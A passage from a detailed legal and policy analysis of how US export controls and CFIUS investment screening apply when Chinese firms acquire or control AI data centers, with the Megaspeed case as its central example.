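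An operator might challenge this. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the agency to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The operator could argue that accepting a new customer transfers no item, and cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS could answer that since 2016 its definition has covered any change in end use. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not overturn all of it. BIS also makes assertions in the rule about the legality of older data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable.

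**Existing services.** A data center that was already providing significant computing to Chinese companies before the rule appeared has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. This includes an operator that a Chinese firm bought earlier and already uses. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions." That threat matters less to an operator that already has enough chips for its purpose than to one that wants more.

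Section 744.24 also exempts "commercial recommender systems," which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, from its license requirement. A Chinese social media company could therefore buy a foreign data center, use thousands of chips for recommendations, and comply with this provision. To detect a switch to training language models, BIS would have to know what the chips were computing, which is much harder than knowing who owns them.

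BIS will review license applications under section 744.24 case by case, so a Chinese buyer could apply and might succeed.

### Licenses for five more countries

The same rule requires a license for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS may also penalize governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or stricter license requirements. Chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements.

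For most operators in these countries, each new purchase now gives BIS a chance to examine who owns them and attach license conditions. Conditions matter because, as BIS pointed out in 2008, anyone who knowingly makes a material change to a license without authorization violates the regulations. BIS could, for instance, require an operator to ask permission before changing owners. But a company with no Chinese parent generally needed no license for chips delivered to these five countries before November 2026, so the hardware already there usually carries no license conditions.

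Morrison Foerster describes the new requirement as applying to chips going "to or within" the five countries. A transfer within Malaysia therefore needs a license even if the new end user isn't Chinese, unless it qualifies for the American exclusion. This makes the unresolved question of whether a share purchase counts as a transfer more important. If BIS decided that a change of parent was a transfer, it would have authority over nearly every sale of a Malaysian company that owns advanced chips, including a sale to a Japanese pension fund. That may be a reason for BIS to avoid such a broad interpretation.

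### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test covers only advanced chips. The Entity List can restrict much more, but it traditionally did not cover separate companies owned by listed organizations, so those organizations could order through unlisted subsidiaries.

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on September 29, 2025, to end this practice. The rule extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. BIS suspended it about six weeks later, effective November 10, 2025, after President Trump's trade talks with President Xi Jinping, in which China agreed to suspend its own new restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS has extended it to January 10, 2027.

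A foreign operator with a Chinese ultimate parent already needs a license for advanced chips, whether or not the parent is on a list. If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will therefore mainly affect the operator's other supplies. An operator with a listed parent could then need a license for much of a data center's network equipment, cooling parts and software. The Exyte case shows that BIS is willing to pursue deliveries of quite ordinary equipment.

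The Affiliates Rule also applies only if BIS has put a company's owner on a list. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, it does not cover companies owned by an organization that meets the legal definition of a "military end user" but that BIS has not named. An AI developer that is not on any list could therefore buy an operator without triggering the rule.

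Even if fully in force, the rule would not treat a takeover as a transfer. It would only change which companies need a license to receive items. If a listed firm bought a data center, the rule would require a license for future deliveries to it, but not for the chips already inside.

### Four purchases

The table shows how these rules apply to four possible purchases by a Chinese AI developer that uses the chips to train language models. In each case, the developer buys shares after November 19, 2026, and the operator remains a separate company.

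| Purchase | License when the shares change hands? | License when the buyer uses more than 12 million TPP? | License for more chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a Malaysian operator | Probably not, but unsettled | Yes | Yes |
| 45 percent of a Malaysian operator | Probably not, but unsettled | Yes | Yes |
| All of a US-headquartered operator in Malaysia | Probably not, but unsettled | Yes | Yes |
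| All of an operator inside the United States | No | Probably not | No |

### A Malaysian operator whose chips are already running

Suppose the operator bought 12,000 H100s in 2025, when it had a Malaysian parent, and now rents them to banks. The Chinese developer then buys all of the operator's shares. If the developer trains a model on the chips, the text clearly required the operator to obtain a license first, because the data center has started to provide significant computing to a company headquartered in China.

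If the developer keeps the banks as customers, the answer is less clear. The operator itself now has a Chinese ultimate parent, so BIS might argue that the whole data center provides computing "for" a Chinese-owned company. But the banks receive the computing, so the more natural reading is that no license is necessary yet.

A purely passive owner would gain no computing power, but this uncertainty still matters because the owner could quickly start using the chips. The developer could lawfully own them for a year while negotiating the banks' departure. Its engineers could then reassign the machines in an afternoon and start a 90-day training run, and the violation would begin only at that point. BIS would have to notice, establish what the chips were doing and respond within those 90 days, in a country where it depends on the local government's cooperation. A rule requiring a license for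 the takeover itself would give BIS notice before the buyer gained control.

### A 45 percent stake

BIS's May 2026 guidance uses the term "ultimate parent" without giving an ownership percentage, which leaves it unclear how the term applies to minority purchases. Suppose a Chinese firm buys 45 percent of a company. If one other investor holds the remaining 55 percent, that investor looks like the parent. If thousands of small shareholders hold it, the Chinese firm could probably choose most of the board, which would make it the parent in practice. BIS has used the more flexible standard of companies "controlled in fact" elsewhere, as in its license exception proposal, but that does not establish what "ultimate parent" means in the guidance.

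The Affiliates Rule would not apply, even if it were in force and the buyer were on the Entity List, because a 45 percent stake is below its threshold. The due diligence duty in the November rule is more relevant because it covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from China. Finding the stake would give a supplier reason to look further, but the stake is not itself listed as a trigger for a license.

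The rule is clear if the Chinese shareholder wants the computing for itself. The operator needs a license once the shareholder receives more than 12 million TPP, because the shareholder is headquartered in China. The same would be true whether that company owned 45 percent of the operator, 5 percent or none of it.

A minority stake is most useful for getting new chips. In Malaysia the operator needs a license for those anyway, and BIS can ask about its shareholders. In a country with no general license requirement, an operator with a 45 percent Chinese shareholder might keep ordering chips as a non-Chinese company, while a wholly Chinese-owned operator could not. The smaller stake could therefore be worth more to the buyer than full ownership, if it still brings real influence. Someone would then have to prove who controls the company, which is also the central question about the Singapore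 importer Megaspeed.

### A US-headquartered operator in Malaysia

The five-country license requirement excludes firms headquartered in the US, so an American company doesn't need a license under it to receive chips at a data center in Malaysia. Suppose the company installs 12,000 chips there and a Chinese developer then buys the company.

The sale removes the reason for the exclusion, but the license requirement applies to an export, reexport or transfer, and the company qualified for the exclusion when the chips were exported. BIS's summary of the rule does not make the exclusion conditional on the company staying American. Unless the sale is a transfer, the new owner seems able to take over the chips without a license. If it is a transfer, the exclusion probably would not cover it, because the chips would be going to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, and the headquarters test applies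 separately.

This separation also matters for later orders. The exclusion covers companies with US headquarters or an American ultimate parent. After the takeover, the operator might still have its head office in Texas and claim the exclusion, but it would still need a license under the headquarters test.

This American company may be the most attractive target in Malaysia because its chips arrive without a license, and so without license conditions. A Malaysian-owned competitor needs a license to buy chips after November 2026, and that license may set conditions on its ownership or customers. BIS should at least know that the American company's chips are in Malaysia, because the exclusion depends on reports from the supplier. But those reports cover deliveries, and a later sale of the company might not require one.

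The November rule limits how the buyer can use this advantage. As with the Malaysian-owned operator, training a large model for the new Chinese parent would require a license under section 744.24.

### An operator inside the United States

In the last and clearest case, a Chinese firm buys an operator in Virginia and the chips stay there. The purchase is not an export, because the chips don't leave the country, nor is it an in-country transfer, which has to take place within a "foreign" country. BIS describes the headquarters test as covering all destinations outside the United States, so the operator could even order more chips from an American supplier without an export license.

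BIS's older opinions that cloud computing is not subject to the export regulations still seem to cover the new parent's remote use of chips in the United States. Section 744.24 refers to data centers "wherever located," but it requires a license only for an export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chips, and an American supplier delivering to an American data center does none of these. BIS also summarizes the provision as applying to overseas data centers.

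A few controls remain. The new owner would need a license to ship the chips to China. The operator's American staff would also have to obey section 744.6, which restricts US persons' support for certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, even when no American item is involved. Training an ordinary commercial language model would not normally fall under that section.

So a Chinese developer would need an export license in Malaysia for activities it could carry out in Virginia without one. It would first have to complete the purchase, which depends mainly on CFIUS.

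## Megaspeed and the problem of hidden control

Under the headquarters test, a supplier must know its customer's ultimate parent. It usually finds out from a company register or by asking the customer, and either source can be misleading. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, had a Chinese parent until 2023. It then changed owners twice and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. US authorities have investigated it since 2024, and it is still unclear who really controlled it.

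### Owning a company and controlling it

A company's legal owner is whoever appears on its register of shareholders, while its beneficial owner is the person who really owns or controls it. The two are usually the same, but a nominee can hold shares for someone else and vote as that person instructs. Using a nominee is often lawful, as when a bank holds shares for its clients, so finding one doesn't prove wrongdoing.

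Practical control is the power to decide what a company does, including who can use its chips. Shareholders normally have this power because they choose the directors. It can also belong to a manager whom nobody overrules, a lender who could seize the company's equipment, or a customer who pays for nearly everything the company buys.

Suppose a Chinese developer gives a friend in Singapore the money to buy a data center company, and the friend runs it as the developer asks. The friend is the legal owner, and the developer is the beneficial owner. Now suppose the friend instead buys the company with her own money but promises all its computing to the developer for five years. She is both the legal and the beneficial owner, yet the developer decides what the chips compute. With perfect information, a supplier applying the headquarters test should catch the first arrangement but would miss the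 second.

### How Megaspeed left its Chinese parent

According to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International. Its parent was the Chinese gaming company 7Road Holdings. In March 2023, five months after the United States introduced its chip controls, ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes this as a sale by 7Road. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, controlled the buyer and became managing director of the acquired company, which took the name Megaspeed that month.

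In November 2023, a newly incorporated Singapore company, Swiftdata, acquired all of Megaspeed's shares. Bloomberg identified Swiftdata as a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Singapore's company register lists Tan as the only director of both companies. Four days after the acquisition, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

BIS's headquarters test took effect in the same month, on November 17. If Megaspeed had still belonged to 7Road, its suppliers would have needed a license to send it advanced chips anywhere in the world. But 7Road had sold the company in March, seven months before BIS published the rule, so the timing doesn't show that anyone arranged the sales to avoid the test.

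Accounts of the original parent differ. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, citing a *New York Times* investigation. State ownership would make the history more worrying, but it would not change the result of the headquarters test, which is the same for private and state-owned Chinese parents.

### What Megaspeed bought

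At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times that amount. Thairath Online puts the number of chips at around 136,000, based on customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, and more than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because Blackwell chips are much faster than H100s, their combined computing power probably exceeded that of the 163,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. But the chips went to several sites in at least two countries, so Megaspeed could not easily have used them all for one training run.

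Many of them went to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, which reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips and installs them in rented data centers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). CoreWeave also owns its chips and rents its buildings.

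Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a combined $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. That total overstates the purchases because, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) points out, it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters also could not establish which deals went through.

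According to the records, Speedmatrix placed its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer on the Entity List. Speedmatrix's four main orders for H100 and H200 servers cover 6,516 machines. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold about 52,000 chips.

### The investigations and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. Singapore began its own in February 2025 and is looking into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation,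 according to its *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026).

Nvidia's decision may not have ended the supply, because Megaspeed also bought through server makers. According to the internal records, Speedmatrix placed an $804 million order with Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision, for 249 computing modules containing Nvidia's GB300 chips. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered them. Nvidia now says it is finishing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

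On November 23, 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, three other Megaspeed companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, listing Swiftdata alone would not have covered its subsidiaries, so BIS had to name each company. Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary is not among the seven.

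In listing the companies, BIS cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that diversion occurred. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

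The public evidence of diversion is mixed. Bloomberg found that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the capacity of its data centers. Cotton's letter, again relying on the *New York Times*, says US officials found restricted chips in their boxes at a Malaysian site. Boxed chips are easy to ship onward, but these had not left Malaysia when officials found them. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, and the internal records don't show any hardware arriving there.

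Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys US export rules. In November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and accounted for all the chips. Alibaba says that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. China has denied that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get around the controls, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

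Governments in the region have been cautious. Malaysia's ministry said its visits to data centers were routine monitoring and denied having cleared Megaspeed after them. By late November it was investigating Speedmatrix for possible diversion and had advised data centers to cut their links with blacklisted companies, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). That advice could matter more to Speedmatrix than the US listing does, because its servers are in other companies' buildings. The listing blocks new chips and spare parts, but the buildings' owners can cut power to the servers already installed. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people linked to it, and has complained of receiving only "limited" help from the United States.

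### Who ran Megaspeed after the sale

By two governments' accounts, Alice Huang was running Megaspeed about 19 months after she had sold it. She gave up her registered ownership in November 2023, and her time as director and managing director ended the same month. But BIS agents interviewed her as the chief executive when they visited in June 2025, and Singapore's authorities describe her as the chief executive and chairperson at the time. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025.

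This is the clearest sign that the legal owner did not control the company in practice, but it does not prove that Tan was her nominee, because founders often sell a company and stay on to manage it. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) still called her the "controlling shareholder," although the register lists Swiftdata as the owner of all the shares. CNA may have meant the beneficial owner or used an outdated description.

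Other evidence is suggestive at best. An interior design firm occupies Swiftdata's registered address (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Neighbors of Megaspeed's office told the news agency AFP that they had seen nobody come or go for months, but holding companies often have no staff, and by then Megaspeed had been under investigation for two years. More importantly, Cotton alleges in his letter that Tan lives in Shanghai and that most of Megaspeed's executives are based in China.

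Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is fully owned and operated outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. The register is consistent with the statement about shareholders, but it can't rule out a nominee. The statement about operations conflicts with the allegation in Cotton's letter. To identify the beneficial owner, investigators would need to know whether Tan paid for the shares, where the money came from, and who is entitled to the profits. Neither government has published that information.

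Even proof that Tan held the shares for Alice Huang might not settle the export question, because the headquarters test applies to companies and Huang is an individual. BIS would have a stronger case if she in turn held the shares for a Chinese company, or if Megaspeed's executives actually ran it from Shanghai, which would arguably put its own headquarters in China. Knowing every shareholder's name therefore may not be enough for a supplier to determine whether the export restrictions apply.

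### Alibaba's prepayment and the pledge

Alibaba is linked to Megaspeed by contracts rather than share ownership. Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On June 18 it paid up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. A source told Reuters that Apex's prepayments for computing in Southeast Asia eventually reached about $4.2 billion, though that total went to Megaspeed "and other companies."

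Two March 2025 entries in the internal records may partly explain where the money went. They list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for 440. If Apex paid both, the deposits account for $3.64 billion of the $4.2 billion.

Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's July order from Aivres cost $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million per module with another $136 million of components included. The systems may have been different models, but the comparison suggests that Apex's deposits covered roughly the full price of the hardware, whereas an ordinary customer's deposit would cover only part of it.

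Some purchases also seem to match particular Apex contracts. One Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered the same number of H200 servers from Aivres. Another entry, listed at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). A rack of 72 GB300 chips performs about 180 petaflops at 16 bits, and at that rate 249 racks would provide exactly 44,820. Megaspeed therefore probably ordered these machines to serve Alibaba, although Reuters could not confirm who used them.

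In May 2026 the short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases with billions of dollars sent through Apex (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claims deserve some suspicion. But the records Reuters later obtained fit this allegation fairly well, though they do not show that the arrangement was illegal. At the time, US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and people familiar with Alibaba's side of the deal say such prepayments are normal, since new cloud companies often wait for a committed customer before they buy chips.

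In return for its money, Apex received a claim on Speedmatrix, which had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. Reports differ on what Speedmatrix or its parent pledged. Cheong and Liang, citing corporate records, describe specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights. The agreement has the same date as the $474 million payment and was still active on November 11, 2026. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, says the collateral was shares in Speedmatrix. AsiaOne, citing the *Financial Times*, says Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business.

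The difference matters because it determines whether Apex could take over the chips without a transfer under US export law.

| Collateral | Reported in | What Apex could take after a default | Would this be an in-country transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified equipment and intellectual property | Cheong and Liang | The machines | Yes, if Apex became their user in Malaysia |
| Shares in Speedmatrix | Stanciuc | The company that owns the machines | Probably not, but unsettled |
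| The entire business | AsiaOne | The machines, or the business as a whole | Depends on how Apex enforced the pledge |

If the pledge covers shares, Apex could acquire Speedmatrix without making a takeover bid. It would lend money to an independent company, wait for it to buy chips, and become its owner if it defaulted. The result would be the same as buying a Malaysian operator, except that the buyer would have paid for the chips before they arrived. Now that BIS has listed both companies, any transfer of the machines themselves to Apex would need a license that BIS would almost certainly refuse.

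### When a customer or lender has control

A prepayment does not by itself give the customer control, and may instead give the supplier leverage, because once Apex has paid Megaspeed, it holds only a promise. A pledge restores some of the customer's leverage, but it normally lets the creditor act only after a default. Until then, Speedmatrix's directors decide how to use the equipment, within whatever limits they have agreed to.

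CoreWeave also relies on secured loans and customer prepayments, and nobody concludes that Microsoft or a bank secretly owns it. But its lenders and customers are mostly different companies, and the lenders want repayment and don't care what the chips compute. Apex was Speedmatrix's customer, secured creditor and main known source of money, so it had both an interest in how Speedmatrix used the chips and a means of pressuring it.

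The refundable deposits could have given Apex the most power. If Megaspeed spent them on chips, it could not readily pay them back. If Apex could then demand a refund at will, it could have forced a default and claimed the collateral, so Megaspeed would rarely have refused its requests. Apex had much less influence if it could ask for a refund only when Megaspeed failed to deliver. The records mention one refund of $50 million, but the conditions are not public.

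Control also depends on whether the company could manage without the customer. If Apex used nearly all of Speedmatrix's chips and nobody else would have financed them, Speedmatrix's directors had little choice about whom to serve. If other customers were waiting, Speedmatrix could have replaced Apex with them when its contract ended in March 2028. Reuters could not establish who used all the equipment, so this question also remains open.

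US export rules do not clearly cover this kind of control. A creditor is not a parent company, so the headquarters test would not count Alibaba as Speedmatrix's ultimate parent before Alibaba enforced a pledge of shares. Exporters must now check for "direct or indirect ownership or control" from China, but BIS does not explain in its summary of the rule whether a loan or a large prepayment counts. CFIUS has its own rules on loans, but Speedmatrix is a Malaysian company.

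Since 2023, the United States has also tried to stop companies from acquiring restricted chips on behalf of Chinese firms, which offers another way to challenge such an arrangement. If Apex paid the full price of the machines, chose them and could keep them after a default, BIS might argue that Speedmatrix was buying them for Alibaba. Speedmatrix could answer that it owned the machines, ran them and sold only computing time. The deciding question would be who bore the risk if the chips lost value, which again depends on the unpublished contracts.

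### A takeover in reverse

The loophole argument concerns a restricted firm buying a company that already has chips. At Megaspeed the order was reversed. 7Road, a Chinese firm, sold the company when it had no such chips, and the company bought them afterward. Both sequences defeat the headquarters test because suppliers apply it at the time of each shipment, when the Chinese parent has either not yet bought the company or already sold it.

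Chip sales are a better way to build up a large fleet than acquisitions, because an acquired company cannot freely order more chips. Megaspeed could keep ordering, and it went from almost nothing to 136,000 chips in about two years. At least half a year of Speedmatrix's shipments arrived after Commerce had opened its investigation.

The seller takes a different risk. If 7Road's sale was genuine, it gave up any right to the chips and would have to rent them like anyone else. If it secretly kept control, it could lose everything if the arrangement were exposed, and its suppliers' unlicensed shipments after November 17, 2023 would have been illegal from the start. No public evidence shows that 7Road kept control. A firm that openly acquires a chip owner does not run the risk of being exposed in this way.

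Megaspeed's true ownership made little practical difference to Alibaba. Its engineers could have rented the same chips from a real Singaporean company or a disguised Chinese one, but only the second would have needed a license to buy them. The November 2026 rule reduces this inconsistency by making the license requirement depend on the customer. The agreement for 44,820 petaflops alone corresponds to about 717 million TPP, 60 times the new threshold. If Speedmatrix is providing that computing, it needs a license to continue after February 17, 2027, except for any part that Alibaba uses for its shopping recommendations.

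Hiding a Chinese owner has also become less useful in Singapore, Malaysia and the other countries with the new license requirement, because a front company there would have to pass as American to avoid needing a license. Elsewhere, a Chinese firm could still sell a subsidiary to a local owner, and the subsidiary could then order chips without a license if the supplier believed the sale was genuine and did not know of plans to serve large Chinese customers.

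## What US investment screening can and cannot review

A Chinese AI developer that bought a cloud company in Virginia could use its chips without an export license, so the main legal obstacle is review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business, including a cloud company. The second premise of the loophole argument is that no other law reliably reviews the change of owner. This is legally false for takeovers inside the United States, but it may be true in practice because a private buyer may not have to report the deal. CFIUS also cannot review the purchase of a cloud company with no American operations, and it usually cannot review a foreign firm's construction of a new American data center.

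### Who counts as a foreign buyer

CFIUS has nine members, most of them heads of government departments, and is chaired by the Treasury Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Part 800 of its regulations covers investments in businesses, and Part 802 covers real estate. After Congress expanded CFIUS's powers in 2018, the Treasury Department revised Part 800 in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020).

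Under Part 800, a "foreign person" is a foreign national, government or company, or any entity that one of these controls. A Delaware company controlled by a Chinese developer is therefore a foreign person. CFIUS can also review a purchase made through a nominee. In one of the regulations' examples, a foreign company that wants to avoid review gives money to a US citizen, who buys all the shares of a US business on its behalf.

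The definition also covers individual owners, whom the headquarters test in export law may miss. If Megaspeed had been a US business, CFIUS could have reviewed its sale to Alice Huang without showing that a Chinese company was behind her, assuming she isn't a US national.

CFIUS's authority covers foreign buyers that use American shell companies, but CFIUS still has to find out who the real buyer is. Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, argue that an adversary can bypass CFIUS entirely by setting up such a company. That is wrong about CFIUS's authority, but it may well describe what happens in practice. They note that people form more than 2 million companies in the United States each year, and that a Treasury rule exempts over 99 percent of the companies that Congress wanted to disclose their owners.

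### What counts as buying a US business

According to CustomsMobile's *U.S. business*, a "US business" is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever controls it. It can be part of a company or a collection of assets. In an example from the regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, an empty warehouse is not a US business, but it becomes one if the buyer also takes over its staff, customer list, equipment and software. By the same logic, an empty data center is only real estate, but a working one with its staff and customers is a US business.

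"Control" means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the owner uses it, and it requires no minimum shareholding. In the regulations' examples, a foreign investor controls a company if it has 7 percent of the votes and the right to terminate significant contracts, or 9 percent and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only the usual protections for minority shareholders does not control the company.

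The 7 percent example fits compute companies well because a buyer that wants a cloud company's chips for itself has to end the other customers' contracts. A right to end those contracts would probably give the buyer control, even with a small stake. CFIUS can also review the purchase of a 50 percent stake even if the buyer agrees not to vote its shares for ten years.

### Minority stakes and TID US businesses

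CFIUS can also review some investments that don't bring control, if the target is a TID US business. "TID" stands for technology, infrastructure and data, and a company qualifies in any of three ways:

- It produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a critical technology.
- It performs certain functions for infrastructure on a list in the regulations.
- It maintains or collects sensitive personal data on US citizens.

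An investment in such a company is a "covered investment" if it gives the investor access to important nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, the right to nominate a director, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. There is again no minimum stake, and one example involves an investor with a 4 percent stake and the right to observe board meetings.

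The infrastructure category is the easiest to rule out for a cloud company. It includes power plants, pipelines and ports, but the only data centers it specifically lists are those where submarine cables come ashore. A large AI data center elsewhere does not qualify just because it is important.

Whether a cloud company falls into the data category depends on its customers. For most types of sensitive data, such as health records, the company must hold information on more than one million people, or plan to. FindLaw reproduces an example in which a medical device company hires another firm to collect patients' data and keep it on that firm's servers, and both are TID US businesses. A cloud company that stores hospital records could therefore qualify, although the firm in the example collects the data as well as storing it. A company that only rents out chips for training AI models may hold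 no such data.

### Does using controlled chips make a cloud company a TID US business?

Critical technologies include many items that need an export license, such as advanced AI chips. But a typical cloud company buys its chips from Nvidia and runs them, so whether it qualifies depends on how one reads the definition's list of verbs, which does not include "use," "own" or "operate."

In *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff takes the narrow view that a data center falls into the technology category if it produces or develops critical technologies, such as controlled hardware or AI systems. Another example in the regulations supports this reading. In it, a company buys a component that is a critical technology, checks that it fits, and builds it into a product that is not a critical technology. The company has not "tested" a critical technology and is not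 a TID US business.

Compute Law Blog's unsigned post *CFIUS and foreign investment review for AI data center deals* takes the broad view, arguing that AI data centers routinely qualify because the chips and software inside them are subject to export controls. Those controls show that the chips are critical technologies, but not that the company housing them produces or develops any. *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, is less definite. It says CFIUS review "may apply," especially to projects with advanced computing or large amounts of sensitive data. That could refer to takeovers, which CFIUS can review anyway.

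The narrow reading is more convincing. The infrastructure list repeatedly uses the words "own or operate," so Treasury could have used them for critical technologies too if it had meant to include users.

However, many cloud companies do more than plug in finished machines. Amazon designs its own chips and clearly qualifies. A company that assembles its own servers is a harder case. If those servers are powerful enough to be subject to export controls, the company is producing a critical technology, unlike the company in the regulations' example. CFIUS could also argue that extensive testing of new chips goes beyond checking that they fit. It does not publish its decisions on individual deals, so outsiders cannot easily tell how it interprets the rules.

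### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. Mandatory filings all involve TID US businesses, so whether the buyer of a cloud company must file depends largely on the disputed question of whether cloud companies count as TID US businesses.

The parties must file if the target works on a critical technology in one of the six listed ways and would need US authorization to export that technology to the investor. They must also file if an investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in any kind of TID US business. The filing is due 30 days before the deal closes, with some exemptions. An AI developer may qualify where a cloud company doesn't, although BIS's decision to rescind its control on model weights complicates this.

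Suppose a private Chinese developer wants to buy all of a Virginia cloud company that runs 12,000 ready-made Nvidia servers. On the broad reading, the developer must file with CFIUS because sending the servers' chips to China would require a license. On the narrow reading, it may close the deal without telling CFIUS, which could still review the purchase later if it found out. A developer owned by the Chinese state would have to file if the cloud company held enough sensitive personal data to qualify.

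A careful buyer has a reason to file even when filing is optional, because clearance brings a "safe harbor" that limits CFIUS's power to reopen the deal, while an unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely. But this incentive is weak for a buyer that expects CFIUS to object and only needs the chips for a few months.

### How long a review takes

The parties can submit either a full notice or a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days. After a declaration, CFIUS may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties it cannot reach a conclusion. Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* advises parties to consider a full notice when the ownership or technology is complicated.

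A full notice begins a review of up to 45 days. If concerns remain, or if a foreign government would control the business, CFIUS normally investigates for up to 45 more days. It can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the President then has 15 days to decide. The process can therefore take up to 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw the notice and refile to gain time for negotiations, as they often do.

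CFIUS can clear the deal, clear it with a mitigation agreement, or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it or order the buyer to sell. The parties abandon many troubled deals before they reach the President. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security, and must also find that other laws do not provide adequate protection. The second finding should be easy to make for a Virginia cloud company, since export law barely restricts how a foreign parent uses chips in the United States.

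The first finding requires CFIUS to regard computing power as a security issue. CFIUS has discretion to do so, because the regulations do not define national security and the factors it considers include American technological leadership. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, called AI "top of mind" in June 2026 and mentioned data centers among the risks, according to MLex (2026). But none of the eight risk categories CFIUS has published, listed in Paul Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, specifically describes a foreign owner using American chips to train its own models. "Technology transfer" probably comes closest.

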